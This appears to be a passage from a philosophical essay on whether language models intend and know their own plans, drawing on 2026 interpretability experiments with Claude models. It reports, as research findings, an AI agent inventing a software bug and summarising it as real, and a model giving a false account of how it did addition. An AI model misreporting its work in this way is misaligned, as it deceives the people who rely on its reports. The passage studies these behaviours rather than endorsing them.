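A person can intend to do something without endorsing the desire behind it. An unwilling addict who phones his dealer, withdraws the money and crosses town intends to get the drug, even if he wishes he didn't want it. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can also reason about how to get what it wants. He uses identification with a desire to explain personhood and free will, so its absence from a network would bear more on those questions than on whether the network has intentions.

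Newer models show some evidence of self-assessment, though not about rhymes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a given pattern of activity makes a model more likely to produce, at that point or later, averaged over many texts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they filled in the model's preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that contradicted someone else's preferences.

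Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. If "BUT" is an objection, it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. It may not be an objection at all, since the model could register that an answer differs from the one it would have given without wanting its own preferences to prevail.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The subject usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when they told the model to think about the subject. They warn that the instruction itself may have caused the word to appear, although it looks like annoyance at failing.

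The researchers found a clearer link between reflection and behaviour in a training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained the model to write a short reflection on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model had to summarise its progress, and graders scored the summary from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Training had also added activity for ethical words inside the model, and when the researchers removed that added activity, the average rose to 0.22.

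What the model had learned to say when asked to reflect also affected what it did when nobody asked. In people, endorsement has this effect among others. The developers chose the content of the reflections, but their outside origin is as weak an objection here as it was before. A more important difference from Frankfurt's account is that the model applied principles to its situation and showed no sign of considering which of its own goals it wanted to act on.

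### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Someone writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's, is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. By this standard, a network that could discover its aim only by reading its own output wouldn't have intended the result.

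The standard shouldn't require agents to know that they will succeed. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the last one will be legible. If it is legible, he has made ten copies intentionally despite his doubt. He does know that he is trying to make ten, and we should look for the same knowledge of the aim in a language model.

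Testing whether a plan is the model's own is difficult because everything a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. If we asked Haiku why it wrote "rabbit", it could reread the couplet and give the explanation any reader would give. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found a way to separate what a model can read from what it can recall of its earlier activity.

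Lindsey, who also led the research on the rabbit couplet, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before a model could answer, he filled in a random word for it, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. He repeated the conversation but added activity representing "bread" inside the model while it was reading the original sentence. The models then disowned the word significantly less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

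The visible text was the same in both versions, so the change in the answer had to come from the added activity. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether the first model denied intending the word in each reply. Adding the activity for an unrelated word was less effective, and adding "bread" after the answer, while the model was reading the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check whether the injection had made it misread the text.

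He tested nine released Claude models, all older than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. In a separate experiment, he told the same model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. It succeeded only about 20% of the time. The best layer for this was about two-thirds of the way through the network, where injection had no effect in the disowned-word experiment. The two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how well a model recognises its own words.

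Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with a stored record of what it was going to say. He calls that record a prior intention because a model's predictions for its own turn determine what it says. Anyone who thinks "rabbit" is only a forecast will say the same about the record. The experiment shows that the model uses something it computed earlier, but it can't show that this was an intention.

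*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a follow-up that doesn't rely on adding an artificial vector. It describes models that could tell when someone else had written part of their reply. The researchers replaced only the stored activity on the user's message, using activity from a different message. When the replacement matched the inserted reply, the models became less likely to flag it. The researchers also tested the reverse, replacing the activity so that it no longer matched a topic the model had chosen freely. They conclude that the model's verdict depends on whether the stored activity matches the reply, and that the model compares the two just before giving its verdict.

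### What the model might be detecting

Critics have mostly examined the experiment in which models report injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it in large open models and found that a model could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This criticism doesn't apply easily to the experiment with the disowned word. An unrelated concept should be at least as unusual as "bread", but injecting one did less to make the model accept the word.

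*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injected thoughts but raises a harder doubt about whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and report it. "Bread" is an odd word to produce after an unrelated sentence, and adding "bread" activity beforehand makes it less odd. The model might therefore be judging how expected the word was, without representing anything as its own plan. Lindsey accepts that he has no direct evidence of such a representation.

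People's knowledge of their own choices can also fail in this way. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most of the time participants didn't notice, and they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. We still take them to have intended their original choice. A model that accepts "bread" after an injection has made a similar mistake, which alone doesn't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge in normal conditions.

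A model may have access to something it fails to report, so its denial is weak evidence about what it can access. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model was reading, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether there had been one. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%.

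### Haiku's account of its addition

Models can also give a confident but false account of how they reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. In the attribution graph, one group of features computed a rough total near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

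The researchers explain this by how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do addition separately, so its explanations didn't have to match its calculations.

Haiku's mistake about its method doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of its aims, since it described the task correctly. Someone who catches a ball can't tell us how her brain worked out where it would land, but she knows she was trying to catch it. Still, the mistake is worse than ignorance of one's own brain, because Haiku reported carrying the 1 and the graph showed no evidence of that step. A person who says she carried the 1 has normally done so.

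Larger models may have better access to intermediate results. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The model could therefore be able to report each intermediate result, even if it described the individual additions as wrongly as Haiku did.

### Access to a planned rhyme

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a couplet. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When they swapped the activity for "fight" with that for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new target, so this is a small example of backward planning in a newer model than the one in the rabbit example.

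It bears on access because, when models report their thoughts, they seem to draw mainly on the activity that the lens picks out. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It was going to say soccer, but when the researchers swapped the activity for "soccer" with that for "rugby", it said rugby. They then divided the representations of various concepts into the part that the lens could read, about 6% or 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

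The planned rhyme therefore seems to be in a form that the model could report. Its appearance in the lens is not very surprising, since the lens picks out activity that makes a word more likely later on, as a planned rhyme does. But not everything that controls a model's writing appears there. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. The count did appear when the researchers asked for it, and altering it changed the model's answer but not where the model broke its lines.

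In the couplet experiment, the researchers changed the planned word but didn't ask the model what it was planning. Asking might not help, because the question could prompt the model to think of a rhyme on the spot. It would be better to adapt the disowned-word experiment. Researchers could let the model read the line about the carrot, supply a second line ending in "habit", and ask whether it had meant to end the line that way. A model that only checked for a rhyme should accept "habit". If the model disowned the word, but accepted it after researchers had replaced the "rabbit" activity at the newline with activity for "habit", its answer would depend on what it had planned.

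### Whose plan it would be

A language model can write as many different characters, and the circuit that finds rhymes when it writes as Claude would presumably also find them when it writes as a pirate. If the agent is the character, the plan doesn't belong to Claude in particular. The agent could instead be the network, in which case the plan can be the network's own whichever character is speaking, but it is less clear what goal the network would have in writing a couplet.

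Post-training gives one character, the assistant, a special position. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect injected thoughts best when they write as that character. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 other characters, from a poet to a demon. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of those replies, but not when the model wrote as Claude. Neither word appeared when the base model was given the same transcripts.

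The trained model therefore seems to distinguish writing as itself from playing a part, at least at the level of a whole reply. No experiment has tested whether it makes the same distinction for individual planned words. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the base model already has the kind of activity that supports reporting, but doesn't seem to favour any character's point of view. Such a network might be able to report a planned rhyme even if the plan belonged to no particular character.
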